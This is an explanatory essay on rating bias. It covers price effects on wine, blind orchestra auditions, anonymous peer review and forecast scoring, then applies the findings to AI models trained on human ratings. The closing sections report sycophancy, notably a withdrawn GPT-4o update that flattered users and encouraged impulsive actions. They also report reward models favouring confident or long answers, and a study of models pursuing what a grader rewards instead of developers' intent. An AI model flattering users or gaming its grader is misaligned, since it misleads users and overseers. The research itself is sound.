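Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues (2008), in *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*, had 20 volunteers taste wine in a brain scanner. The volunteers believed they were tasting five wines, priced from $5 to $90 a bottle. According to Scientific American's *Paying for Pleasure*, there were only three, and two were served twice, once at a high price and once at a low one. Caltech reports that volunteers liked the "$90" wine better than the "$5" one and the "$45" wine better than the "$35" one. A higher price also increased activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region that researchers associate with pleasure.

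The volunteers sipped the wine through a plastic tube and had little to think about except the price. In *Price information influences the subjective experience of wine* (2021), Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues tested false prices in a livelier setting, a public event at the University of Basel. There, 140 visitors each tasted three Italian red wines that cost 10, 32 and 65 Swiss francs, once without a price and once with a real or false one.

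On a six-point scale, visitors rated the cheapest wine 2.53 for pleasantness when they saw its real price and 3.04 when they saw a false price of 40 francs. The most expensive wine's rating fell from 2.60 to 2.36 when it was labelled 16 francs instead of 65, but that drop could easily be due to chance.

Even the increase for the cheapest wine is weak evidence. Werner and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02 from a test that counts only increases. A test that counts differences in either direction gives about 0.05, and they did not correct for running many tests. Visitors also showed no clear preference among the three wines when the labels were correct. If people enjoy wine much more when it is expensive, visitors should have liked the 65-franc wine more than the others.

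Researchers also disagree about whether high prices make wine seem better or low prices make it seem worse. Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, repeated the scanner experiment with 30 people and had them taste the wines again a week later without prices. Goldstein (2020), in *Half-Blind Tasting*, ran a pilot experiment without deceiving the participants. Almenberg and Dreber (2011) told people a high or low price before or after they tasted a wine.

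| Study | Effect of a high price | Effect of a low price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Werner and colleagues | Higher ratings | No clear effect |
| Almenberg and Dreber | Higher ratings, but only from women told before tasting | No reduction |
| Schmidt and colleagues | No clear effect | Lower ratings |
| Goldstein | Weaker than that of the low price | Stronger than that of the high price |

In Schmidt's study, people liked the same wine better at €18 than at €3. The low price may have put them off, but this is less clear because the tasting without prices took place on another day. If they happened to enjoy wine more that day, the study would overstate how much the low price put them off.

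Reviews can have similar effects. Werner and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which people liked wines more after seeing good reviews and less after seeing bad ones.

### Whether price changes the experience

A drinker who rates an expensive wine higher may taste no difference but assume that it must be good. Or expecting to enjoy the wine may make the drinker enjoy it more. Baba Shiv, one of Plassmann's co-authors, supports the second explanation. He told Stanford News (2008) that price changes people's experience of a product.

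The brain scans are weaker evidence for this than they may seem. *Wining about Neuroeconomics* (2008), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, questions why researchers don't just ask people which wine they like best. Scans could help if people were only pretending to like the expensive wine, because brain activity is harder to fake. But Schmidt and colleagues note that the brain's valuation system responds to expected rewards as well as experienced ones. A high price could therefore increase activity there because people look forward to the wine, even if it tastes no better to them.

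Varying when people learn about a product is a better test of whether the information changes its taste or only their verdict. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) describes a 2006 experiment in which people drank beer with added vinegar. They rated it lower if they learned about the vinegar before tasting than if they learned about it between tasting and rating. The timing should not have mattered if the information changed only their verdict. It therefore probably changed how the beer tasted, although people may also be reluctant to revise an opinion they have already formed.

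Almenberg and Dreber's results suggest that price can work in the same way, since hearing a high price before tasting raised women's ratings of the wine. But because the effect appeared only in women, it could be due to chance, so the evidence is less convincing than for beer.

If price does change the experience, someone who rates a wine higher because it supposedly costs $90 is accurately reporting their own pleasure. The rating is misleading if a friend uses it to choose a wine to serve from a plain jug, or if a competition uses it to compare winemakers. A winemaker could then get a better rating by raising the price without improving the wine. By contrast, someone who believes a false statement because it is familiar is wrong however that judgment is used.

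### Price as a guide to quality

Antonio Rangel, another of Plassmann's co-authors, says in *Price tag can change the way people experience wine, study shows* (2008) that price and quality are correlated, so it is natural for the brain to take price into account. That is reasonable if more expensive wines usually taste better to people who don't know the price.

Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues tested this with more than 6,000 ratings of 523 wines by 506 people. The wines cost from $1.65 to $150 a bottle. Neither the tasters nor the servers knew anything about a wine except its colour. Tasters rated each wine "bad", "okay", "good" or "great". About 12% of tasters had some wine training, such as a sommelier course.

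Untrained drinkers rated wines that cost ten times as much about four points lower on a scale converted to 100 points, while trained drinkers rated them about seven points higher. The difference between the groups is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.015), but the trained drinkers' preference for expensive wine is less certain (p = 0.095). Across all drinkers, price explained only about 0.1% of the variance in ratings (a correlation of about −0.03). An ordinary drinker can therefore learn almost nothing from a wine's price about how enjoyable it will be.

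Ordinary drinkers may still taste some difference between cheap and expensive wines. The visitors in Basel found the more expensive wines more intense even without seeing a price, but they did not like them more. Goldstein and colleagues also describe experiments by Roman Weil in which people tried to pick the odd one out of three glasses, two of which held the same wine. The two wines were similar, except that one came from a much better year, or was the producer's superior bottling, and cost about ten times as much. People were right about 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and those who were right were about as likely to prefer the cheaper wine as the more expensive one.

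Trained drinkers may prefer expensive wine because they are better at recognising quality, because they have learned to like what the wine trade values, or because they had unusual tastes before they took a course. Their preference for higher-priced wines can't show which explanation is right, because critics influence prices. Goldstein and colleagues cite evidence that the critic Robert Parker's ratings raised the prices of Bordeaux wines. If wine courses teach people to share critics' tastes, graduates will tend to prefer expensive wines even if nobody else would enjoy them more.

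### Inconsistent judges and biased judges

Even without an agreed measure of quality, researchers can check whether a judge gives the same wine the same score twice. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) tested 65 to 70 expert judges this way each year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges scored 30 glasses without knowing that three of the glasses came from the same bottle.

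Only about 10% of the judges scored all three glasses of the same wine within the same medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked. The competition awarded its medals based on tastings of 30 wines in a row, which may tire anyone's palate, so the same judges might do better with fewer glasses.

Hodgson's results show that the judges were unreliable, which is different from being biased. Suppose one judge scores three glasses of the same wine at 84, 90 and 96. These scores are unreliable, but they may be right on average. Another judge always gives the wine 90 without a label and 94 with a famous one. This judge is consistent but biased by the label, if the score is supposed to depend only on what is in the glass.

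In the rating model, unreliability comes from the noise, e, and this bias comes from the weight on style, b. If all the judges on a panel share the bias, averaging their scores reduces only the noise, so the competition has to hide the label.

Inconsistent scoring also limits how well a judge's scores can measure quality. If a judge's two sets of scores for the same wines correlate at 0.5, the judge's scores can't correlate above about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with any measure of quality, except by chance. Consistent scores can still be poor measures of quality, as can the scores of essay readers who agree closely.

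## Changes to evaluation that reduce the influence of style

A wine competition loses nothing by hiding the label, because judges don't need it to taste the wine. Hiding a style cue is riskier when the cue is also a guide to quality. In the rating model with a weight of 0.3 on quality and 0.6 on style, hiding style raises validity from 0.30 to about 0.38 if style and quality are unrelated. If they correlate at 0.5, hiding style lowers validity from about 0.55 to the same 0.38. Hiding style improves validity only when the correlation is below about 0.14, assuming that raters don't start to judge quality more carefully once style is hidden.

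### Screens at orchestra auditions

In the 1970s, most major American orchestras began to put a screen between the player and the jury, at least in the early rounds of auditions. *Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000) describes these auditions. Each candidate has a number instead of a name and plays set excerpts for five to ten minutes. Some orchestras roll out a carpet to muffle footsteps that could reveal the candidate's sex. In others, a woman may take off her shoes while the male personnel manager makes the sound of footsteps.

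A screen hides gestures, clothes and reputation, but Goldin and Rouse could study only its effect on women, because the audition records listed little more than names. They had records of 7,065 musicians at eight orchestras. Overall, women did slightly worse relative to men when there was a screen. Goldin and Rouse suspected that screens had attracted weaker female candidates, so they looked at musicians who had played the same type of round with and without a screen. The table shows how often these musicians advanced.

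| Round | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preliminary, no semifinal to follow | 28.6% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 22.5% |
| Preliminary, semifinal to follow | 20.0% | 13.3% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Semifinal | 38.5% | 56.8% | 36.8% | 29.5% |
| Final | 23.5% | 8.7% | 0% | 13.3% |

The famous claim that screens improve women's chances by 50% fits the rise from 19.3% to 28.6% in certain preliminary rounds, so it applies only to those rounds. The striking result for finals is based on four successes in 17 performances with a screen and two in 23 without. In semifinals the screen seemed to hurt women, perhaps because juries who could see the players were trying to advance more women.

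After adjusting for the year and other differences, Goldin and Rouse estimated that the screen raised women's chances, relative to men's, by 11 percentage points in the first kind of preliminary and 33 points in finals. The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly −2 to 24 points and −2 to 69 points. The estimated effect on being hired was about one point and could easily have been due to chance. Goldin and Rouse acknowledged these weaknesses and relied on the evidence as a whole.

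Critics think too much weight has been put on the study of blind orchestra auditions. Reason's *A Famous Study Found That Blind Auditions Reduced Sexism in the Orchestra* quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman, who objected to making a big deal of estimates with such large standard errors. *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* notes that the best p-value in the main table, 0.042, rises to about 0.33 after a correction for eight tests. That correction is harsh because the eight tests are really four, each done with and without extra controls, but correcting for four still gives about 0.17. A column in The Japan Times (2019) defended the study partly because blind auditions really exist, unlike the contrived tasks in many laboratory experiments. This makes the result more relevant to real hiring but doesn't make the estimates more precise.

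Parodi, Périvier and colleagues (2024), in *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities*, found a clearer pattern in records from 13 French orchestras. They analysed 1,339 performances from later rounds, all by musicians who had passed the first round behind a screen. Their model implies these odds of a woman getting through, relative to a man's.

| Women's share of players of the instrument | Screen | No screen |
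| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Juries who could see the players favoured whichever sex usually plays the instrument. With a screen, the rarer sex did better, perhaps because only the most able had persisted with an unusual choice. If so, the juries who could see the players were treating sex as a sign of ability and favouring the less able group. An average across all instruments would hide most of this bias, which may be one reason the American results are so unclear.

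Neither study measured how well the new musicians later played in the orchestra. Parodi and colleagues assume that juries decide correctly when a screen hides the player. This is plausible for judging sound, but a screen also hides how a player follows a conductor or leads a section, and American orchestras rarely use one in the final round.

### Anonymous papers and applications

Academic journals can hide authors' names from the experts who review their papers. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) measured how much a name matters in *Nobel and novice* by sending reviewers a finance paper co-written by a Nobel laureate, Vernon Smith, and a little-known researcher, Sabiou Inoua. Only 23% of reviewers recommended rejection when they saw Smith's name alone, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw Inoua's alone. The effect is very large, but the study tested a single paper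 whose authors had an unusually wide gap in fame.

A trial at the journal *Functional Ecology* tested anonymity on well over a thousand real submissions. Fox (2023), in *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias*, reports that naming the authors helped those from richer countries and made no difference to the rest. It also didn't change how women did compared with men. Anonymity reduced the advantage of authors from richer countries even though about 60% of reviewers said they knew or suspected who the authors were, and 90% of their guesses were at least partly right. Reviewers were also more willing to take on anonymous papers, and decisions came about three and a half days sooner.

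In PLOS Blogs' *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review*, Hilda Bastian is less convinced. She found no analysis plan published in advance, and the researchers were editors of the journal they studied. They did not follow papers through to publication, and their main measure of success included rejected papers that the journal allowed authors to resubmit. Bastian lists ten randomised trials of anonymous review. Most found no effect, but most were small, and the earlier large ones were all in medicine.

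A conference can also withhold authors' names until reviewers have submitted their first scores, as one computer science conference did. Shah (2023), in *The role of author identities in peer review*, found that reviewers then changed the overall score in 7.1% of reviews, and that the changes had no clear relation to the rank of the authors' institutions. Recording the first scores lets others see what reviewers changed after learning the names.

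Anonymity can backfire when raters would have used the hidden information to help someone. In a French trial, the state employment agency removed names, addresses and other personal details from the applications for a random selection of jobs. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* reports that the gap in interview rates between minority applicants and others widened from 2.4 to 13 percentage points. The researchers suggest that employers who could see an applicant's background made allowances for gaps in employment, which anonymity prevented. Only 62% of the invited firms agreed to take part, and they seem to have been unusually open to minority applicants, so compulsory anonymity might have a different effect.

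An Australian experiment also found that anonymity removed a preference for the group it was meant to protect. In *Going blind to see more clearly*, Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017) asked over 2,100 public servants to shortlist five of 16 fictional candidates. Participants were 2.9% more likely to choose a candidate with a woman's name than the same candidate without a name, and 3.2% less likely to choose one with a man's name. They knew the exercise was for research, so they may have been fairer to women than they would be in private.

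### Scoring guides and separate scores

When an organisation can't hide style from raters, it can give them a scoring guide that lists the qualities that count and describes what each score means, as in a structured interview. A rater who has to find three pieces of evidence in an essay may pay less attention to its handwriting.

In an experiment published in 2020, David Quinn gave 1,549 teachers the same piece of a young child's writing, with a hint that the author was either Black or white. Teachers were 4.7 percentage points less likely to rate the writing as meeting the standard for the child's grade when the hint suggested a Black author. Quinn found no such gap when teachers used a guide with specific criteria. The experiment tested the effect of race, not style, but the result suggests that irrelevant impressions have more influence when the standard is vague.

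Scoring guides do not reliably stop raters from rewarding polish. In 2010, Ali Reza Rezaei and Michael Lovorn wrote two answers to an essay question. One was well written but did not fully answer the question, while the other answered every part but was full of spelling and grammar errors. Raters gave too much weight to the errors even with a guide. In 2007, Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of scoring guides and concluded that guides can make scoring more consistent, especially with examples and training, but do not make it valid by themselves.

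Scoring each quality separately has a similar limit, because the halo effect can raise every score. Scoring everyone's first answer before anyone's second should help, because a rater then has less chance to carry an impression from one of a person's answers to the next. In 1980 John Bernardin and Earl Pence found that training raters to avoid the halo effect made their scores less alike across qualities but also less accurate, presumably because some people really are good at several things.

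Practice on examples works better. In a 1994 meta-analysis, David Woehr and Allen Huffcutt found that raters became about 0.8 standard deviations more accurate when they practised on sample performances and learned the correct scores. Experts usually set those scores, though, so the training may also teach raters any taste for polish the experts have.

A scoring guide also shows the people being judged how to get a good score. If an essay earns a point for quoting a source, students will learn to include a quotation whether or not it supports the argument. Keeping the guide secret delays this, but it is unfair to students who want to know what good work looks like.

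### Comparing essays in pairs

Many raters find it easier to say which of two essays is better than to decide whether one deserves a 4 or a 5. In comparative judgment, each rater sees a series of pairs and picks the better essay in each. A statistical model then gives every essay a strength that best explains all the choices. In the usual model, the chance that essay A beats essay B is

1/(1 + e^−(a − b))

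where a and b are the strengths of the two essays. Equal essays each win half the time, and an essay one unit stronger wins about 73% of the time. Because raters don't give marks, it no longer matters that some mark more harshly than others.

In 2019, San Verhavert and colleagues combined 49 such assessments and found that reliability reached 0.70 after about 10 to 14 comparisons per essay, and 0.90 after 26 to 37. Each comparison covers two essays, so 100 essays with 30 comparisons each need 1,500 decisions. To save time, some systems pair essays that appear evenly matched based on earlier results. Tom Bramley showed with simulations that this inflates the usual reliability figure, which can be high even if the raters choose at random.

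There is less evidence on validity. In 2016 Jeffrey Steedle and Steve Ferrara tested paired comparisons against ordinary scoring of the same essays. The paired comparisons correlated slightly better with scores on a multiple-choice writing test, which has no handwriting or length to reward. But such a test covers only part of what makes a good essay.

Comparing essays in pairs, like averaging their scores, does not remove a preference that the raters share, such as one for long essays. Seeing two essays side by side may even make a difference in length more obvious.

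### Scoring forecasts by results

For some kinds of work, an organisation can wait for the result instead of asking for an opinion. Forecasting tournaments do this with probabilities. Their usual scoring rule comes from Glenn Brier, a meteorologist who proposed it in 1950. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the score is

(q − o)²

where q is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. Some tournaments add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.

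The two advisers described earlier pick the same stocks and are right 75% of the time. The calibrated one always claims to be 75% sure, and the bold one 90% sure.

| | Calibrated (75%) | Bold (90%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score when right | 0.0625 | 0.01 |
| Score when wrong | 0.5625 | 0.81 |
| Average score | 0.1875 | 0.21 |

The bold adviser does better on most stocks but worse on average. In general, if a forecaster is right with probability p but claims q, the average score is

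p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term depends on how much the forecaster knows, and the second penalizes misstating it. The penalty is the same for overstating and understating, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

A short record can still mislead. If the two advisers each forecast 24 stocks, the bold one will score better whenever at least 20 turn out right, which happens about a quarter of the time. With 240 stocks, the bold one's chance of scoring better falls below 1%.

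Barbara Mellers and colleagues studied what makes forecasters more accurate in a tournament funded by the American intelligence agencies. Five university groups competed over two years to predict political and economic events. Mellers's group randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions and reported in 2014 that short training in probability and working in teams each improved accuracy. Elite teams made up of the top 2% of forecasters from the first year did better still. All three changes improved calibration and forecasters' ability to tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The group's forecasts were the most accurate in the tournament in both years.

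The tournament shows that organisations can identify good forecasters by their results instead of their manner. It does not show that scoring made anyone more accurate, because there were no unscored forecasters for comparison. The method also relied on questions with clear answers within a fairly short time, and a jury, or an employer hiring someone for a ten-year job, cannot wait for hundreds of results.

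People can also game results. A forecaster can improve an average score by answering only easy questions. If only the winner gets a prize, a forecaster may do better to exaggerate and hope for luck. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish the death rates of heart surgeons' patients. In a 2003 paper, David Dranove and colleagues compared these states with others and found that surgeons had shifted operations towards healthier patients, and that sicker patients had worse outcomes.

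### Making raters answer for their judgments

Raters may think harder if they have to justify their scores. In 1983 Philip Tetlock gave people the evidence from a murder case in different orders. Whatever they read first had more influence on their verdict, unless they knew before reading that they would have to explain their verdict. Telling them after they had read the evidence did not help, which suggests that accountability changed how they took it in. But people who know what their audience thinks often agree with it, so a rater whose boss likes charm may reward charm even more.

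What raters are held accountable for also matters. In 2017 Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand tournament forecasters to be held accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. Those held accountable for accuracy forecast better than those held accountable only for reasoning, but people held accountable for reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others.

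Paying raters for accuracy requires a known right answer, and even then money may do little. Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered students in Nairobi very large rewards for solving problems that commonly mislead people. The students took 40% longer but did only slightly better, if at all. More effort does not help a rater who lacks the necessary knowledge. Where there is no right answer, organisations often check raters against one another instead. This gives each rater a reason to guess what the others will say, and style is easy to agree on when everyone notices it.

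### What universities use instead of student ratings

Some universities have given student ratings less weight. In 2018 the University of Southern California stopped using them in decisions on promotion and tenure, and turned to reviews by other teachers. The same year, an arbitrator ruled that Ryerson University in Toronto could not use student ratings to measure teaching effectiveness in promotion and tenure decisions. He recommended teaching dossiers and classroom visits by colleagues. The University of Oregon replaced its numerical ratings with a survey about specific parts of students' experience, to be read alongside teachers' own reflections and reviews by colleagues.

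*It's time to change the way we evaluate teaching*, from the University of Kansas's Center for Teaching Excellence, proposes a similar mix for the university, with a guide that departments can adapt to their subject. The proposal would keep student ratings as one source among several, because students can help spot problems in a course.

There is little evidence on whether these replacements identify better teachers. Classroom visits and dossiers take much more time than questionnaires. Colleagues may respond to delivery too, as the principal in Ambady and Rosenthal's study of silent clips may have done.

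Combining several measures helps most when they have different faults. Suppose student ratings and colleagues' reviews each have a validity of 0.2. Their average has a validity of about 0.28 if the ratings and reviews are uncorrelated, but only about 0.23 if they correlate at 0.5, as they might if students and colleagues enjoy the same lively lectures.

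## Which findings carry over to AI models trained on human ratings

Developers often use people's ratings to decide how to change an AI model, and one round of training can change its whole manner, whereas a lecturer with poor ratings can change only so much before the next term. If people rate AI models the way they rate each other, raters' weaknesses may therefore matter even more for AI than for teaching.

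### How ratings train a model

In the standard method, a developer has a model write several answers to the same question and asks people which they prefer. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, usually with the same formula that turns comparisons of essays into scores. The developer then has the original model write many new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A feedback-trained model is one that its developer has adjusted to score higher with people or with a program that predicts their ratings.

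Like programs that score essays, reward models learn from people's ratings and can pick up people's mistakes. Writers who knew how the essay-scoring program e-rater worked could get undeserved scores from it.

Human ratings are only part of modern training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mixture of signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight on each signal affects how the model behaves.

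### What happens when style is cheap

Optimisation pressure is how strongly and how often a process changes a performer to raise the performer's ratings. A lecturer may get ratings twice a year and can ignore them. A reward model can score every answer an AI model writes during training, and the training responds to every score.

The rating model shows why this matters. It gives quality a weight of 0.3 and style a weight of 0.6. Suppose a performer can raise quality by q and style by s, and that each gets harder to raise the further it goes. The performer then maximises

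0.3q + 0.6s − c_q q²/2 − c_s s²/2

where c_q and c_s are how costly quality and style are to improve. It pays to improve quality until a little more would cost as much as it adds to the rating, which happens at q = 0.3/c_q. In the same way, s = 0.6/c_s.

| | Both costs are 1 | Style is ten times cheaper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improvement in quality | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Improvement in style | 0.6 | 6 |
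| Rating gained through quality | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rating gained through style | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| Style's share of the gain | 80% | 98% |

When style becomes easy to produce, the rating rises about eightfold, but the work is no better than before. Someone who saw only the ratings would think the performer had improved greatly.

Quality does not fall in this example, because work on style does not make quality harder to improve. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied the more worrying case, in which tasks compete for the same time or attention. They showed that paying people for what is easy to measure can make them neglect the rest. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may stop teaching what the test leaves out. If the numerical example keeps both costs at 1 but adds a further cost of 0.5qs, work on style does make quality harder to improve. Style stays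 at 0.6, but quality falls from 0.3 to zero. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may sometimes do better to pay a fixed wage. The equivalent in training would be to optimise less strongly for ratings that miss much of what matters.

Changing a model's style seems to take little training. Researchers have made models sound far more authoritative with just a one-sentence instruction, though no such instruction can give a model knowledge it lacks. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biased examples making up less than 1% of the data were enough to create a significant bias towards particular formats.

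Ratings with these weights can still improve quality. Suppose a developer has a model write 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest rating. If quality, style and noise are independent and normally distributed, that answer will on average be about 0.7 standard deviations better than a typical one and 1.4 standard deviations more polished. But this method can only choose among answers the model already writes, while training can make its answers far more polished than those.

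### Confident answers and missed errors

People tend to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy, and they do the same when they rate AI answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had several models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some answers authoritative and others cautious. Paid raters marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table shows how many answers each group thought contained an error.

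| Answers | Raters | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers of each kind, too few to be sure that authoritative answers contained more errors. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be chance.

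These raters were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. In a similar experiment, the researchers hid test items in which one of the two answers belonged to a different question, and raters gave that answer the lower score more than 97% of the time. So nearly all of them were paying attention, but these items don't test whether raters check facts. To test that, a developer could plant factual errors in otherwise good answers.

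Raters also showed a halo effect, marking the mismatched answers as less factual even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Asking for separate scores may not solve this. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), raters favoured answers with factual errors over answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring each quality separately made AI judges more accurate about facts but did not significantly help paid human raters. Similarly, delivery raised every separate score in one of the Dr. Fox experiments.

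The models in the 2023 study are now very old, but newer reward models have a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the one that led a standard ranking. When two answers were equally wrong, all five tended to score the one stated directly above the one that began by admitting doubt. They were also worse at picking a correct answer over a wrong one when the correct answer expressed doubt. An AI model trained with such a reward model would learn to sound sure whether or not it was right.

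### Longer answers and what users want

Essay readers gave higher scores to longer essays, and people who rate AI answers do the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers from 21 models, which 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023. Among answers to the same question, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, after adjustment for which model wrote it, how relevant it was and several other features. Lists and headings added 1.93 points. When people later compared two answers from the same model, length added only 1.84 points.

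Public rankings of models have the same problem. On Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimated how the ranking would look without the effect of style. They added style to the usual formula for paired comparisons, so that the chance of model A beating model B becomes

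1/(1 + e^−(a − b + gz))

Here a and b are the models' strengths and g is the weight that voters give to length. The length difference, z, is the number of tokens (words or word parts) in A's answer minus the number in B's, divided by the total in both. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens therefore count as almost equal in length (z = 0.02), and answers of 40 and 20 tokens as very different (z = 0.33). Li and colleagues treated headings, bold text and lists similarly.

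Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models of 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to share first place on hard questions. Arena later added emojis and tone to the correction, and models known for an expressive style, such as Grok-3, dropped in the ranking. Answers with a very positive tone had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. A rival ranking described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also adjusts for length and formatting, and for how long an answer takes to load.

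These corrections can remove too much, for the same reason that correcting teachers' ratings for grades can. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a longer answer may be better because it explains its reasoning. A cleaner test changes one sentence and leaves everything else alone. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes such a test with clauses that begin "rather than". All four reward models scored a sentence higher with the clause than without it. Adding a different clause of the same length produced most of the same increase, which means that much of the increase came from the extra text.

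One objection is that style is part of what users want. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and an answer can be too short to be useful. Chen and colleagues found evidence that people have real preferences about length. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave less credit for length. The estimates imply that someone who always asked for shorter answers would give almost none, although few people in the data came close to always asking. The researchers counted 24% of people asking for more length or detail at least once and 7% asking for less, but their count missed many indirect requests.

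People thought longer answers were more factual, while the density of names and numbers in an answer had almost nothing to do with how factual it seemed. Their belief that longer answers are more accurate could be wrong, so a developer who provides long answers isn't necessarily giving users what they want, as would be the case if length were only a matter of taste.

Even when most raters really do prefer long answers, a developer who trains on everyone's ratings together will give long answers to the minority who want short ones. Adapting the model to each person might help, but Chen and colleagues found that information about a person improved predictions of that person's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points. They typically had only six conversations per person, too few to estimate individual tastes well.

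### Agreeable answers

Agreeing with a user changes what the answer says, so it is closer to lenient grading than to a pure style cue. AI researchers call excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy".

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began to withdraw it within days. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

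OpenAI's tests before release had looked good. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so despite having plenty of ratings, it had no substance criterion for this fault.

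This is unusually direct evidence of how ratings change the behavior of whoever is being rated, but it does not come from an experiment. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI did not report how the model would have behaved without the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment.

Experiments confirm that people rate agreeable answers highly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 models with people who gave advice. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than the people did. When members of an online forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

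In one experiment from a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either an agreeable model or a less agreeable one. Those who talked to the agreeable model ended up about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher. Nobody knew who was right in these conflicts, so some participants may have deserved the support. In other experiments, people read about conflicts in which forum users had judged the writer to be wrong, and agreement had the same effects.

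The researchers also varied the tone of some answers. Warm, human-sounding answers and neutral ones had about the same influence on whether people thought they themselves were right, so the effect came from the agreement. Making a model sound less friendly would therefore not solve the problem.

Training a model to sound warmer can still make it less accurate. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers did this to five models. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on important tasks and endorsed more false beliefs, especially when the user seemed sad. This looks like the case that worried Holmström and Milgrom, in which more of one quality means less of another. The models' scores on standard tests did not fall, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the change.

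Reward models, like people, tend to favour answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could get right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The researchers tried to remove this bias by deleting the part of the models' internal signal that tracked agreement, but this also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

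### Findings that depend on how developers evaluate

Advisers who exaggerate their confidence lose credibility when listeners can easily see that they were wrong. Whether this carries over to AI models depends on when people rate the answers. A user may click thumbs-up on a confident answer about tax and find the mistake a year later. For questions with known answers, developers can check the result instead of using a human rater, as they now do in much training on mathematics and programming, so a wrong answer earns nothing for sounding sure.

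But a check that gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else still favours guessing, because "I don't know" never earns the point. Developers would have to score a model's stated probabilities, as forecasting tournaments do, to encourage good calibration.

Raters with a reason to care about substance may also be less swayed by style. Students in one of the Dr. Fox experiments gave less undeserved credit for delivery when they had an incentive to learn, and someone who needs working computer code will soon notice if it fails. But the people who discussed their own conflicts also had something at stake and still preferred the agreeable model, so an incentive to find out the truth doesn't help if the rater doesn't want to hear it.

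Whether a reward model favours long answers depends on how its developers trained it. Fein and colleagues tested this with school mathematics problems. They compared a wrong answer of about 180 words with a correct one of similar length, then with a correct one padded to nearly 480 words. An older reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the bias towards length, did so less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored the short wrong answer above the long correct one. Greenwald and Gillmore's grade correction also risks overcorrecting.

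Performers can also exploit the checkable results that replace raters, as teachers do when they coach students for an exam. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a similar tendency in AI by asking whether a model does what its developers intend or what it expects its grader, the automated process that scores its work, to reward. The two usually coincide, so the researchers had to separate them.

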